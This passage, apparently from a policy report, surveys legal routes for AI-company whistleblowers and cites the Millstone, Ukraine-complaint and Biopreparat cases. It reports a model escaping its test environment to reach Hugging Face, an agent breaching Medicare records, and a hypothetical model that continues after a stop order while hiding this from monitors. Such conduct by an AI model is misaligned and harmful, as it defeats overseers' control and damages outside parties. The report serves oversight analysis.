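Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how much these duties can fail to cover. In July, a model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues report that it escaped its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI took days to notice, by Kokotajlo's account, and did not tell the public first.

OpenAI had the Medicare breach on record by August 12, 54 days after it happened, and took another 29 days to tell the Australian government.

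SB 53 probably didn't require a report of either incident. There is no sign that anyone died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. That leaves only the category for deceptive models. It might cover the escape to Hugging Face if the model deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but breaking through a technical barrier isn't obviously deception. Nothing public suggests that the Medicare agent tried to deceive anyone at OpenAI.

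Even if the law had covered the Medicare breach, its 15-day deadline would have run from when OpenAI discovered what had happened, so the 54 days before that wouldn't have counted. The report would have been due by August 27 at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. A deadline that starts at discovery also does little to make a company search its logs sooner, and a company that searches less often will have fewer incidents to report. Meeting the deadline wouldn't have informed the Australians either, because the report would have gone to an office in California that has no duty to forward it.

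An OpenAI employee who saw the record in mid-August could have filled part of this gap. US law makes it a crime to break into a computer intentionally, and nobody knows how courts will apply this law to an AI agent that no human told to break in. But California's general whistleblower law requires only that an employee have reasonable cause to believe that someone violated a law, so it might well have protected a report to an American agency, though it is much less clear that it would have protected an email to the Australian government.

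Congress noticed the Hugging Face incident. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to a pending federal bill. If Congress passes such rules, an employee who finds a faulty test environment could report it as a violation without having to argue about how many people it might hurt.

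### The EU's AI Office

At the end of November 2025 the European Commission opened a reporting channel to its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes how it works. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members of AI companies can submit a report in any official EU language and attach documents. They may stay anonymous and still answer the office's questions through a secure inbox. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 whether the matter falls under its authority. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, it should report what it has done.

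Outsiders have a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires them to identify themselves. An insider who used it by mistake would lose the anonymity that the whistleblower tool offers.

For about the first eight months, people who used the whistleblower tool had to rely mainly on confidentiality, because the EU Whistleblower Directive did not cover reports of AI Act violations until August 2, 2026. The AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the act the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

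The directive protects more people than SB 53. Koivula and Koch's guide to it for AI insiders lists contractors, suppliers, job applicants, trainees and former workers, along with colleagues and relatives who might suffer for helping. If the company demotes or fires someone after a report, it must prove that the report was not the reason. People can report inside the company or directly to an authority, and a reasonable but mistaken report still qualifies for protection.

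The directive doesn't cover dangers that break no law. An employee could report that a model is poorly protected against theft, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether employees could report a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model. That is a large gap, since insiders are the people who know most about models that nobody outside the company has used. The directive also excludes certain national security matters, and it allows employees to reveal trade secrets only when that is necessary to expose a violation.

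The directive applies only if EU law governs the working relationship, so a researcher in San Francisco on a Californian contract can use the tool without gaining the directive's protection. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, advises staff in the United States that the SEC's whistleblower program may protect people who report to the AI Office, but only through a separate procedure that requires a lawyer's help. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have also promised not to retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, and this promise covers dangers as well as violations. The AI Office would find it easier to enforce the promise than a dismissed employee in California would.

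Even inside the EU, a national authority may be a safer recipient than the AI Office. Koivula and Koch, writing before the tool existed, expected whistleblowers to be best protected if they reported to a national authority, which could refer the case upwards. The directive's chapter on *External reporting and follow-up* requires each country to appoint such authorities and give them adequate resources. The authorities have seven days to acknowledge a report and, like the AI Office, three to six months to give feedback. But countries have put the directive into national law with varying care, and when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet named anyone to receive reports about AI.

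The AI Office has stronger powers than the Attorney General of California. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. If its tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can ask the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model from the market, and can fine a provider that fails to comply. The office can therefore act on a danger without first finding that the provider broke a promise. It has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use them.

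### Laws that protect warnings of danger

New York's labor law can protect warnings about lawful activity without a threshold of 50 casualties. Section 740 protects a worker who reports something she reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to LawAI, this covers significant harm to even one person. The section also covers independent contractors. Before going to a public body, the worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer, but there are exceptions, including one for imminent and serious danger.

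New York would protect the pathogen tester better than California does, because she would not have to estimate casualties or show that her job made her a covered employee. But she would still need to tell someone able to act, and New York's Attorney General has no general power to stop the release of a dangerous model either.

Illinois is another such state. LawAI cites a state statute that protects employees who disclose, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

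Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply much the same test nationwide and extend it to national security dangers. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers government employees, so courts have decades of practice in applying it. They consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be.

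Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, tested the phrase after she told The Washington Post in 2003 that her force had too few officers. Among other things, she said that a parkway near Washington had two officers on patrol when it should have had four, and that accidents had increased. The government fired her. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the law protected her statements about the parkway. The danger was traffic accidents rather than a catastrophe, but she had named the road, the number of officers and a consequence that had already begun.

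An AI warning would need similar detail. Suppose an OpenAI employee had written in June 2026 that an upcoming hacking test would run in an environment with a known weakness, and that a model that got out could reach other companies' networks. This warning would probably meet the legal standard because it identifies a mechanism, a date and a victim. A warning that AI may kill everyone within a decade describes far worse harm, but it would probably fail for lack of specificity because a court would have no agreed way to judge its likelihood. Employees are therefore more likely to meet the standard if they report the nearest concrete fault instead of the largest fear behind it.

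The bill would protect reports made within the company as well as to the government, and would stop employers from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the version that Grassley and Coons proposed for the annual defense bill, because it also covers contractors and offers stronger remedies. A rival House draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also has whistleblower provisions.

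It is unclear whether the Grassley–Coons text survived the negotiations over the defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, lists nothing on AI whistleblowers in its titles on procurement and research. This is weak evidence that the text was dropped, because an employment provision would more naturally appear in a later title or in the division for "other matters". Employees of private laboratories should treat the federal protection as a proposal until the president signs a bill containing the text.

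*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes a House proposal to track AI incidents within the Defense Department, with protected disclosures. The proposal could be confused with Grassley's bill, but it would not give laboratory staff the general protection in that bill.

### What the FTC can demand

No federal agency has clear authority over catastrophic AI risk. The FTC comes closest to being able to use an insider's evidence. Its main power is to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the documents it has subpoenaed from Anthropic and OpenAI are relevant to that power.

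Deception is easier to prove than unfairness. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for some danger, and its records show that it skipped the tests, FTC investigators can compare the statement with the records. They can demand written answers and sworn testimony as well as documents. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An AI agent breaking into databases of personal records might qualify. The FTC's authority extends to foreign victims if important parts of the conduct took place in the United States, so it could in principle examine the Medicare breach.

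Other dangers are harder to fit within the commission's authority. If a model is difficult to control but remains inside the company, there are no customers to mislead, and if the company has promised nothing about the model, there is no statement to test. The commission also usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It typically obtains an order telling the company what to do, and seeks penalties if the company later breaks the order.

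Investigators also have to know what to ask for, because a company with billions of agent logs can answer a broad request with more material than any agency could read. An insider can tell investigators the name of the test, the week it ran and who received the results. The FTC is a federal authority, so SB 53 would protect a covered employee who brought it evidence of a catastrophic danger, and California's general law would protect any employee who reported suspected deception.

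### George Galatis at Millstone

The nuclear industry is a harsher test, because its regulator had clear jurisdiction, its own engineers and inspectors on site. In 1992 George Galatis was a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran the Millstone nuclear power station in Connecticut. He noticed that at each refueling, crews moved Unit 1's whole core of hot fuel into a storage pool. Under the plant's safety documents, they would normally move about a third. Crews had also started moving fuel as little as 65 hours after shutdown, though the rules required them to wait 250. Working faster shortened the shutdown and saved money, but nobody had shown that the cooling system could handle so much heat if other equipment failed.

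Galatis argued with his managers for well over a year, then went to the NRC. Its staff had known for years that the plant unloaded the full core. Many plants did so, and the staff considered it safe where the cooling system was adequate, but they had not checked the practice against Millstone's license. In August 1995 Galatis and an activist group petitioned the commission to suspend the license.

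By then, people other than the officials who had overlooked the problem were involved. In December 1995 the NRC's inspector general criticized the agency for failing to enforce its own requirements. Unit 1 had shut down for refueling in November, and the NRC told the company to show that it would follow its license before restarting the reactor. In January 1996 the NRC put Millstone on its watch list of troubled plants.

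Time put the story on its cover on March 4, 1996. By the end of the month, all three reactors at Millstone were shut. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, acknowledged the agency's failure, and over the following months the commission ordered an independent check of the plant's design and outside oversight of how Northeast Utilities treated employees who raised concerns. It also asked nuclear operators across the country to show that their plants matched their safety documents. In December 1997 it fined Northeast Utilities $2.1 million, then a record. Two of the reactors eventually restarted, but Unit 1 never did.

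Time deserves only part of the credit, because the NRC had already begun to act and the inspector general had done much of the necessary work. But more than three years had passed since Galatis's discovery, and the cover made it politically difficult for the NRC to settle the matter quietly. People still dispute how much danger the full unloading posed. The investigations did establish that the company had violated its license for years and that the NRC had known and not stopped it.

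The law protected nuclear workers from retaliation throughout this time, but Galatis still described harassment at work, and he left the company. The law gave him grounds to sue an employer that punished him, but no way to make the NRC check the license it had issued.

### Expertise, jurisdiction and capture

The NRC's failure at Millstone looks like a mild case of regulatory capture, in which an agency gradually adopts the outlook of the industry it oversees, even without bribery. The staff saw the same practice at many plants, heard from operators that it was normal, and stopped asking whether the rules allowed it. AI regulators could drift the same way, especially because they get most of their technical information from the companies they oversee. If every laboratory lets agents work with little supervision, an official who has seen only those laboratories may assume this is the industry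 standard.

AI regulators also start with less expertise than the NRC had. California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General were not set up to judge whether a model can deceive its monitors, and LawAI urges both to develop that expertise or get it from others. An insider can partly make up for the gap by explaining, to a reader who has never trained a model, what a test measures and which result would have been reassuring. The legal question is often easier than the technical one, because a lawyer who doesn't understand the model can still see that a company skipped a test it had promised to run.

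Galatis's case also shows why it is worth complaining in writing even to an agency that may ignore the complaint. His complaint was dated and referred to a document that the agency held. When the inspector general asked who had known what, the answers were in the files. An employee of an AI company who sends a regulator a dated warning creates the same kind of evidence. If the danger later causes harm, neither the company nor the agency can easily claim that nobody foresaw it. The record has less force while it stays secret, and California exempts employees' reports from its open-records law.

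Regulators are therefore useful for concerns that an insider can tie to a rule, a promise or a document the company does not want to hand over. They are much less useful when the danger is new and nobody has broken a rule. If an employee had reported the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 to California's Attorney General, the office could have done little except forward the report to the federal government, where the people able to judge it work for the NSA.

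## Telling an intelligence or defense agency

An employee who wants the NSA's cryptographers to examine a problem may struggle to reach them, because security agencies mostly hear about AI from companies, through agreements that lawyers negotiate. An employee who reaches the right office may also have less legal protection than one who reports to a regulator, because Congress wrote most of the relevant laws for government staff and contractors.

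### Who takes a report from an individual

| Recipient | Individual reports | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Yes, from anyone, including anonymously | Theft, espionage, hacking, terrorism |
| Defense Department inspector general | Yes, through a public hotline | Wrongdoing or danger in the department's programs and contracts |
| Congressional intelligence committees | Yes, but they need not act | Conduct of intelligence agencies |
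| NSA's AI Security Center | No route meant for individuals | Attacks on AI systems, security flaws |
| Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No route meant for individuals | Testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks |

The FBI is the easiest agency to reach, and it can act quickly when the facts point to a crime. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, spent about a year copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account. Google's security staff took his laptop on January 4, 2024, and FBI agents searched his home two days later. An agent in a field office may know little about machine learning, so a report should open with the suspected crime. A model resisting shutdown in a test is not evidence of a crime, and the people who sort tips might not know where to send a report about it.

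The Defense Department's inspector general can examine contracts, programs and officials across the department, including the NSA. The office would suit an engineer who finds that a model on a military network invents intelligence reports, but not one worried about a commercial product the department has never bought.

The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the security agencies. They can question the head of the NSA in private, so they are useful to someone who has already warned the agency and heard nothing back. An employee without a security clearance can also write to them, but LawAI has doubts about whether California's SB 53 protects reports to Congress.

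In 2023 the NSA set up its AI Security Center, which works with companies, other agencies and foreign partners to help defend AI systems against foreign attackers. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the NSA's key role in a voluntary program in which the government tests companies' models. The agency's deputy director would not say which companies take part, so an employee may not know whether her employer already talks to the NSA.

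The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a civilian body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its staff test models for dangerous capabilities under agreements with developers. They could probably understand an alarming test result better than the FBI could, but they cannot order a company to do anything.

Even the names of these offices are unsettled. In an October 2026 notice, the NSA calls its center the Super Intelligence Security Center, using the Trump administration's new term for advanced AI. The notice also mentions a NIST Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the Commerce center under a new name. In September, *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the NSA was creating a new AI division and that the future of its main office for working with industry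 was unclear.

An employee in California has some protection whichever executive agency she tells. The FBI, the NSA and the Commerce center are all presumably "federal authorities" under SB 53, so a covered employee could tell any of them about a catastrophic risk. Federal criminal law also forbids retaliating against anyone, including by interfering with her job, for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime. But prosecutors enforce that law, and it doesn't let a dismissed employee sue for compensation herself.

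### Staff of federal contractors

An AI employee whose company sells to the military may have better protection than any AI law offers. Section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code bars defense contractors and subcontractors from punishing an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a violation of law connected with a Defense Department contract. It also protects her if she discloses what she reasonably believes is evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Teresa Chambers's warning about a parkway met that standard. The clause on danger doesn't mention a contract, so an employee could argue that it covers a model the military has never used.

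Many of the leading AI companies now do business with the Pentagon. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the Pentagon announced deals worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies in 2025. In May 2026 it made agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their technology on classified networks. Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, was not among them.

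The statute protects "an employee of a contractor" and does not expressly require her to work on the government's project. But the 2025 award to OpenAI was an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that Congress exempted from much of procurement law, and a company could argue that such an agreement doesn't make it a contractor under section 4701. An employee should therefore find out what kind of agreement her employer signed before she relies on the statute.

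She must also choose a recipient on the statute's list:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress;
- an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
- a court or grand jury;
- a Defense Department employee who oversees or manages the contract;
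- someone at the company with responsibility for investigating or dealing with misconduct.

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but its AI researchers would not qualify as recipients of a protected disclosure unless they oversaw the contract. An employee who emailed them about a dangerous model might not be protected, but would be if they sent the same email to the inspector general.

If the company retaliates, she has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the agency refuses relief, or 210 days pass without a decision, she can take the company to federal court and ask for a jury. The company cannot make her sign these rights away.

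Section 4712 of title 41 gives similar protection to the staff of civilian agencies' contractors. However, it does not cover an employee of an intelligence agency's contractor if her disclosure relates to an intelligence activity or if she discovered the information while working for the agency. The Pentagon's contracting rules contain the same exclusion. Neither statute would protect an engineer who installs a model at the NSA and finds analysts using it for illegal searches, so she would have to rely on the weaker intelligence law.

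Congress may soon extend the ordinary contractor protections. Existing law bars a company from retaliating at an official's request, unless the request is a binding order within that official's authority. The U.S. Congress' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) is meant to protect whistleblowers when a federal employee orders the reprisal. According to a law firm's alert, *Senate mulls expanding whistleblower protections for contractors*, the bill would also replace the term "employees" with the broader "protected individuals".

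The Senate passed its version in May, and the House passed its own in July. On November 30 the House debated the Senate's bill, S. 4631. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that supporters won the voice vote, but the member who had moved the bill then objected that too few members were present, and the House postponed the decision. Newsroom America's *House Returns Week of November 30 With Whistleblower, Transplant and Affordability Bills* (2026) lists the bill "as amended", so the Senate would have to agree to the changes before the president could sign it. The bill would not help staff of an AI company with no federal contracts.

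### The 1998 Act and the Ukraine complaint

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors a way to tell Congress about secret matters, but the original act did not protect them from retaliation. A presidential directive in 2012 and a statute in 2014 added protection for agency employees, and Congress extended it to contractors' staff in 2018. These later rules rely mainly on inspectors general and agency heads to remedy retaliation, and generally don't let the whistleblower sue.

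The act covers an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, or a lie to Congress about one. A difference of opinion about policy doesn't count. The procedure is as follows:

1. The whistleblower takes the complaint to an inspector general, either at the agency or for the intelligence community as a whole.
2. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, it goes to the head of the agency or, for the community-wide inspector general, to the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the agencies.
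3. That official has seven calendar days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the whistleblower may contact the committees directly. She must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and follow instructions for making contact securely.

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer used this procedure to complain about President Trump. In a phone call on July 25, Trump had asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent, while the White House was withholding military aid to Ukraine. The officer had not heard the call but had collected accounts of it from several officials.

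The first stage worked as Congress intended. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent, and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on August 26, 14 days after receiving it. Maguire had until September 2 to forward it.

He consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. On September 3 the department's lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern, and that the seven-day duty did not apply, because the complaint was about the president's diplomacy and not an intelligence activity under Maguire's authority. Maguire kept the complaint. The act gave the whistleblower no clear way to bypass him, since the right to go directly to Congress depended on a failure by the inspector general, and Atkinson had done what the act required.

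Atkinson got around the obstruction by writing to the committees on September 9 that a complaint existed, without describing it. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House committee, issued a subpoena on September 13 and made the dispute public. Within a week, newspapers reported that the complaint involved Trump and Ukraine. On September 25, the White House released its record of the call and let the committees read the complaint, more than three weeks late. The public could read most of the complaint the next morning.

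The White House had released the military aid on September 11, two days after Atkinson's letter. But by then it had known about the complaint for weeks, and Congress was also pressing it over the aid. The House impeached Trump in December, the Senate acquitted him in February 2020, and Trump dismissed Atkinson that April.

Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. This answers the Justice Department's argument, but a determined director could still withhold a complaint past the deadline. The 2019 complaint reached Congress because an inspector general told lawmakers it existed and a committee chairman from the opposing party wanted to read it.

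The act is of no use to most AI employees. Someone who maintains a model for the CIA might use the act to report that officers are breaking the law with that model. But a tester who finds that a commercial model can help make a pathogen could not use it, because selling a dangerous product isn't an intelligence activity.

### The cryptography disclosures, by date

The best recent evidence of how security agencies handle an AI danger comes from a case in which Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Managers at both companies approved the disclosures, so the case shows a good deal about what agencies do with information but very little about how they would treat an employee who came to them without the employer's approval.

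The companies have not said when they first told the government. According to anonymous sources in a Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" on AI-powered cryptography research since October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November, both at the NSA's request. OpenAI also paused its research. The NSA therefore probably knew of the danger at least a month before the public did, though its request to Anthropic may have reflected a general worry rather than a specific discovery.

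On November 30, Anthropic published its separate attack on newer, lattice-based encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the company had first shown the results to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. Anthropic had evidently decided that specialists without security clearances could safely read this work, but it made the opposite decision about the weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

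On December 2, the NSA called on the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Its guidance listed several methods to find and remove, some of them common in websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency acknowledged that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

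Later that week, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, backed the claim after a briefing from the Americans. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), it confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, and it too saw no immediate threat. A second government's support was useful to the public, though both governments relied on evidence they would not show.

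In their joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks.

On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much tighter control over this kind of research. Under its proposals, people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography would have security clearances, and the agency would see any significant finding first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Sam Altman said in a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

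By then the public still had no official list of the affected algorithms, and no description of the methods or of how much weaker the cryptography was than people had assumed. Keeping the methods secret had a clear purpose, but the reasons for withholding the algorithms' names were weaker, because experts could study the NSA's guidance for hints. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, recounts that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, another prominent security expert, wrote that a source had told him one such curve was broken, in cryptographers' technical sense of the word. A foreign intelligence service could have followed the same reasoning as Valsorda, while a hospital deciding which systems to replace first had only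 rumors to guide it.

Soghoian, an independent security researcher, understands that the cryptographers the government briefed are sworn to secrecy. He worries that organizations will rush their upgrades and disable important systems. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, named no algorithms in its December 3 statement and appeared to discuss only Anthropic's published work. The delay before the NSA's announcement gave officials time to coordinate with large companies, but most system owners learned of the problem too late, and in too little detail, to prepare.

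The companies also gave up some control over their research. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that the pause privately frustrated Anthropic's researchers very much, partly because Chinese laboratories might catch up. Experts pointed out that a clearance rule would probably shut foreign employees out of research they had written themselves. So a researcher who takes a discovery to a security agency should consider whether she will be allowed to keep working on it.

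### Vladimir Pasechnik

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a research institute in Leningrad, travelled to Paris on business and defected. Canadian diplomats reportedly turned him away before British ones took him in. His institute belonged to Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines but existed mainly to develop biological weapons. The Soviet Union had signed a 1972 treaty banning such weapons.

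British intelligence had Pasechnik questioned for months by two people who could judge what he said: Christopher Davis, a doctor in the Defence Intelligence Staff, and David Kelly, a microbiologist from the government laboratory at Porton Down. Western agencies had suspected a Soviet program, especially after anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Pasechnik described one perhaps ten times larger than they had believed. He told his questioners about strains of plague that resisted antibiotics and plans to spread diseases from cruise missiles.

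Britain shared this information with the United States, and both governments kept it private. They were negotiating arms cuts and the reunification of Germany with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and feared that a public accusation would strengthen his hard-line opponents. In May 1990, about seven months after the defection, the British and American ambassadors confronted Soviet officials in Moscow. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with Gorbachev in person soon afterwards.

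Soviet officials denied everything but eventually agreed to visits. In January 1991 a British and American team toured four Biopreparat sites, including Pasechnik's old institute. The hosts had had months to clean up and refused to answer many questions. Still, the visitors saw equipment that made little sense for vaccines. At a laboratory in Siberia, a scientist let slip to Kelly that the staff worked on smallpox, which his superiors then denied.

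Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the program existed and ordered an end to it. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect one another's sites. The inspections broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign visitors. Pasechnik first told his story publicly in early 1993, more than three years after telling the British.

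Private diplomacy got inspectors into buildings that the Soviet Union had hidden for more than 15 years, and they knew where to look from Pasechnik's information. The admission came only after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it is hard to credit diplomacy with it. Publicity in 1989 might have brought the visits forward, or it might have ended Gorbachev's cooperation. The secrecy clearly did harm, because the diplomatic warning gave Biopreparat time to hide evidence while scientists and legislators elsewhere knew too little to demand more.

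Pasechnik was an unusually valuable source because he had run part of the program and intelligence officers could check his account against satellite images and earlier reports. They needed him, so they kept talking to him. An AI employee with a single worrying test result would have less to offer and would probably get less attention.

### Skill, speed and silence

Pasechnik's questioners and the NSA's cryptographers had the expertise to judge the secrets they were given. There is much less reason to think intelligence agencies can tell whether a model is deceiving its developers, because most people who study that problem work at AI companies or in independent research groups. An agency might have to ask these companies for help, and the report might be about one of them.

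The agencies handled information securely in these two cases. The British and Americans protected Pasechnik's account for years, and nobody has published the methods behind the cryptographic attacks. It is harder to say how long an agency should keep a warning secret, because the people who need to repair a weakness may be outside government, and the longer they go without hearing of it, the longer they are exposed.

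How quickly a warning reaches senior officials depends on the route it takes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how a government-run project to build AI as capable as humans might handle emergencies. It uses as a model CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But only a government official could start a CRITIC message. An engineer who calls a tip line must first persuade someone that the warning should go through a faster channel.

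People who report to a security agency may never learn what it did. The FBI does not usually update those who send it tips, and an agency that acts in secret cannot easily explain why a company's behavior has changed. Someone who reports a foreign theft may be unable to tell whether the agency is acting against the thief or has not opened the report. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, commits to reporting back within months. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for technical staff in which concerns would have to be resolved as well as recorded, and a representative would speak for employees who want to stay anonymous. AI company employees have no such channel to the NSA today.

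The silence is especially worrying when the agency may benefit from the danger. Because the NSA breaks codes as well as making them, a weakness in encryption may be useful to it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the flaws that the companies found, but concedes that only people with access to classified information could know. He told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The NSA's advice in December did favor defense, since replacing the encryption would also make it harder for the NSA to exploit.

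Security agencies also tend to look for an enemy. They know how to respond to a Chinese spy who steals model weights, but a model that evades its own developers involves no foreign government, and the remedy might be for an American company to slow down. Officials may resist that remedy because their job is partly to win the race for leadership, which an employee may believe is itself the danger. In a statement on the cryptographic discoveries, quoted by Caputo and colleagues, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton called cooperation essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security".

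That may be changing. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million to report security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days. As Vincent describes it, they would also have to tell the Pentagon about past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. The bill thus covers dangers that can arise without a foreign enemy. But it puts the duty to report on companies, and its title, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, presents employees mainly as threats.

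## How a safety concern becomes a security matter

An insider's warning can become a matter of national security even if she never takes it to a security agency. An official, an executive or a journalist may later describe it that way, and the description affects who handles the warning and which responses they consider.

Scholars call this process securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that an issue becomes a security issue when a speaker presents it as a threat to the survival of something people value, and an audience accepts measures that would normally break the rules. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, President George W. Bush presented terrorism as a threat to the United States and its way of life, and Congress and the public accepted exceptional measures. These included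 the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers and became law within seven weeks.

E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares calling an issue a security threat to placing a bet or making a promise, because saying the words performs an act. But the issue becomes a security matter only if the audience accepts the claim. Buzan and Wæver later defined securitization as a "successful speech act" (quoted in Stritzel 2007), and they call an attempt alone a securitizing move. Jacob Coxon made such a move in September 2026 when he told the public that AI might kill everyone. Senator Sanders accepted it, President Trump did not, and the government has not halted AI development.

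According to the 1998 book, a move is more likely to succeed if the speaker describes a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out. It also helps if the speaker has authority and points to something the audience already fears. Coxon told the right kind of story but had little authority, while a defense secretary has a great deal.

The theory doesn't establish whether a threat is real. Wæver generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where people can argue about them, but an invading army is a security threat on any sensible view. So showing that somebody has securitized AI is not an argument that AI is safe.

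The main objection to the theory is that security agencies often need neither a speech nor an audience. Didier Bigo and other scholars of the Paris School point to the daily work of police, border guards and analysts, who turn people and things into security matters by vetting them and entering them in databases. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) counts American export controls on computer chips and visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as results of successful securitization. These measures may have begun that way, but a consular officer who refuses a visa today is just following a procedure. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, the EU and China, similarly finds that the theory better explains why AI reached the security agenda than what institutions then did about it.

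The objection matters to insiders because a report can become a security matter without anyone announcing it. An official already treats it as one by forwarding it to a counterintelligence office or shortening the list of people allowed to read it.

### One model, three descriptions

Suppose an engineer finds that an internal model sometimes continues a task after its operators tell it to stop, and that it hides this from the monitoring software. The developer can't explain why. People could describe the problem in at least three ways.

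| Description | Question people ask | Remedies they consider | Who mostly decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe product | Is the model fit to use or sell? | Retraining, fewer permissions, a delayed release | The company |
| A risk to the public | Should anyone build such models yet? | Outside testing, licenses, a pause | Legislators and regulators |
| An advantage a rival state could seize | Who else has the model, or could steal it? | Guarded weights, vetted staff, secrecy, faster development | Security officials |

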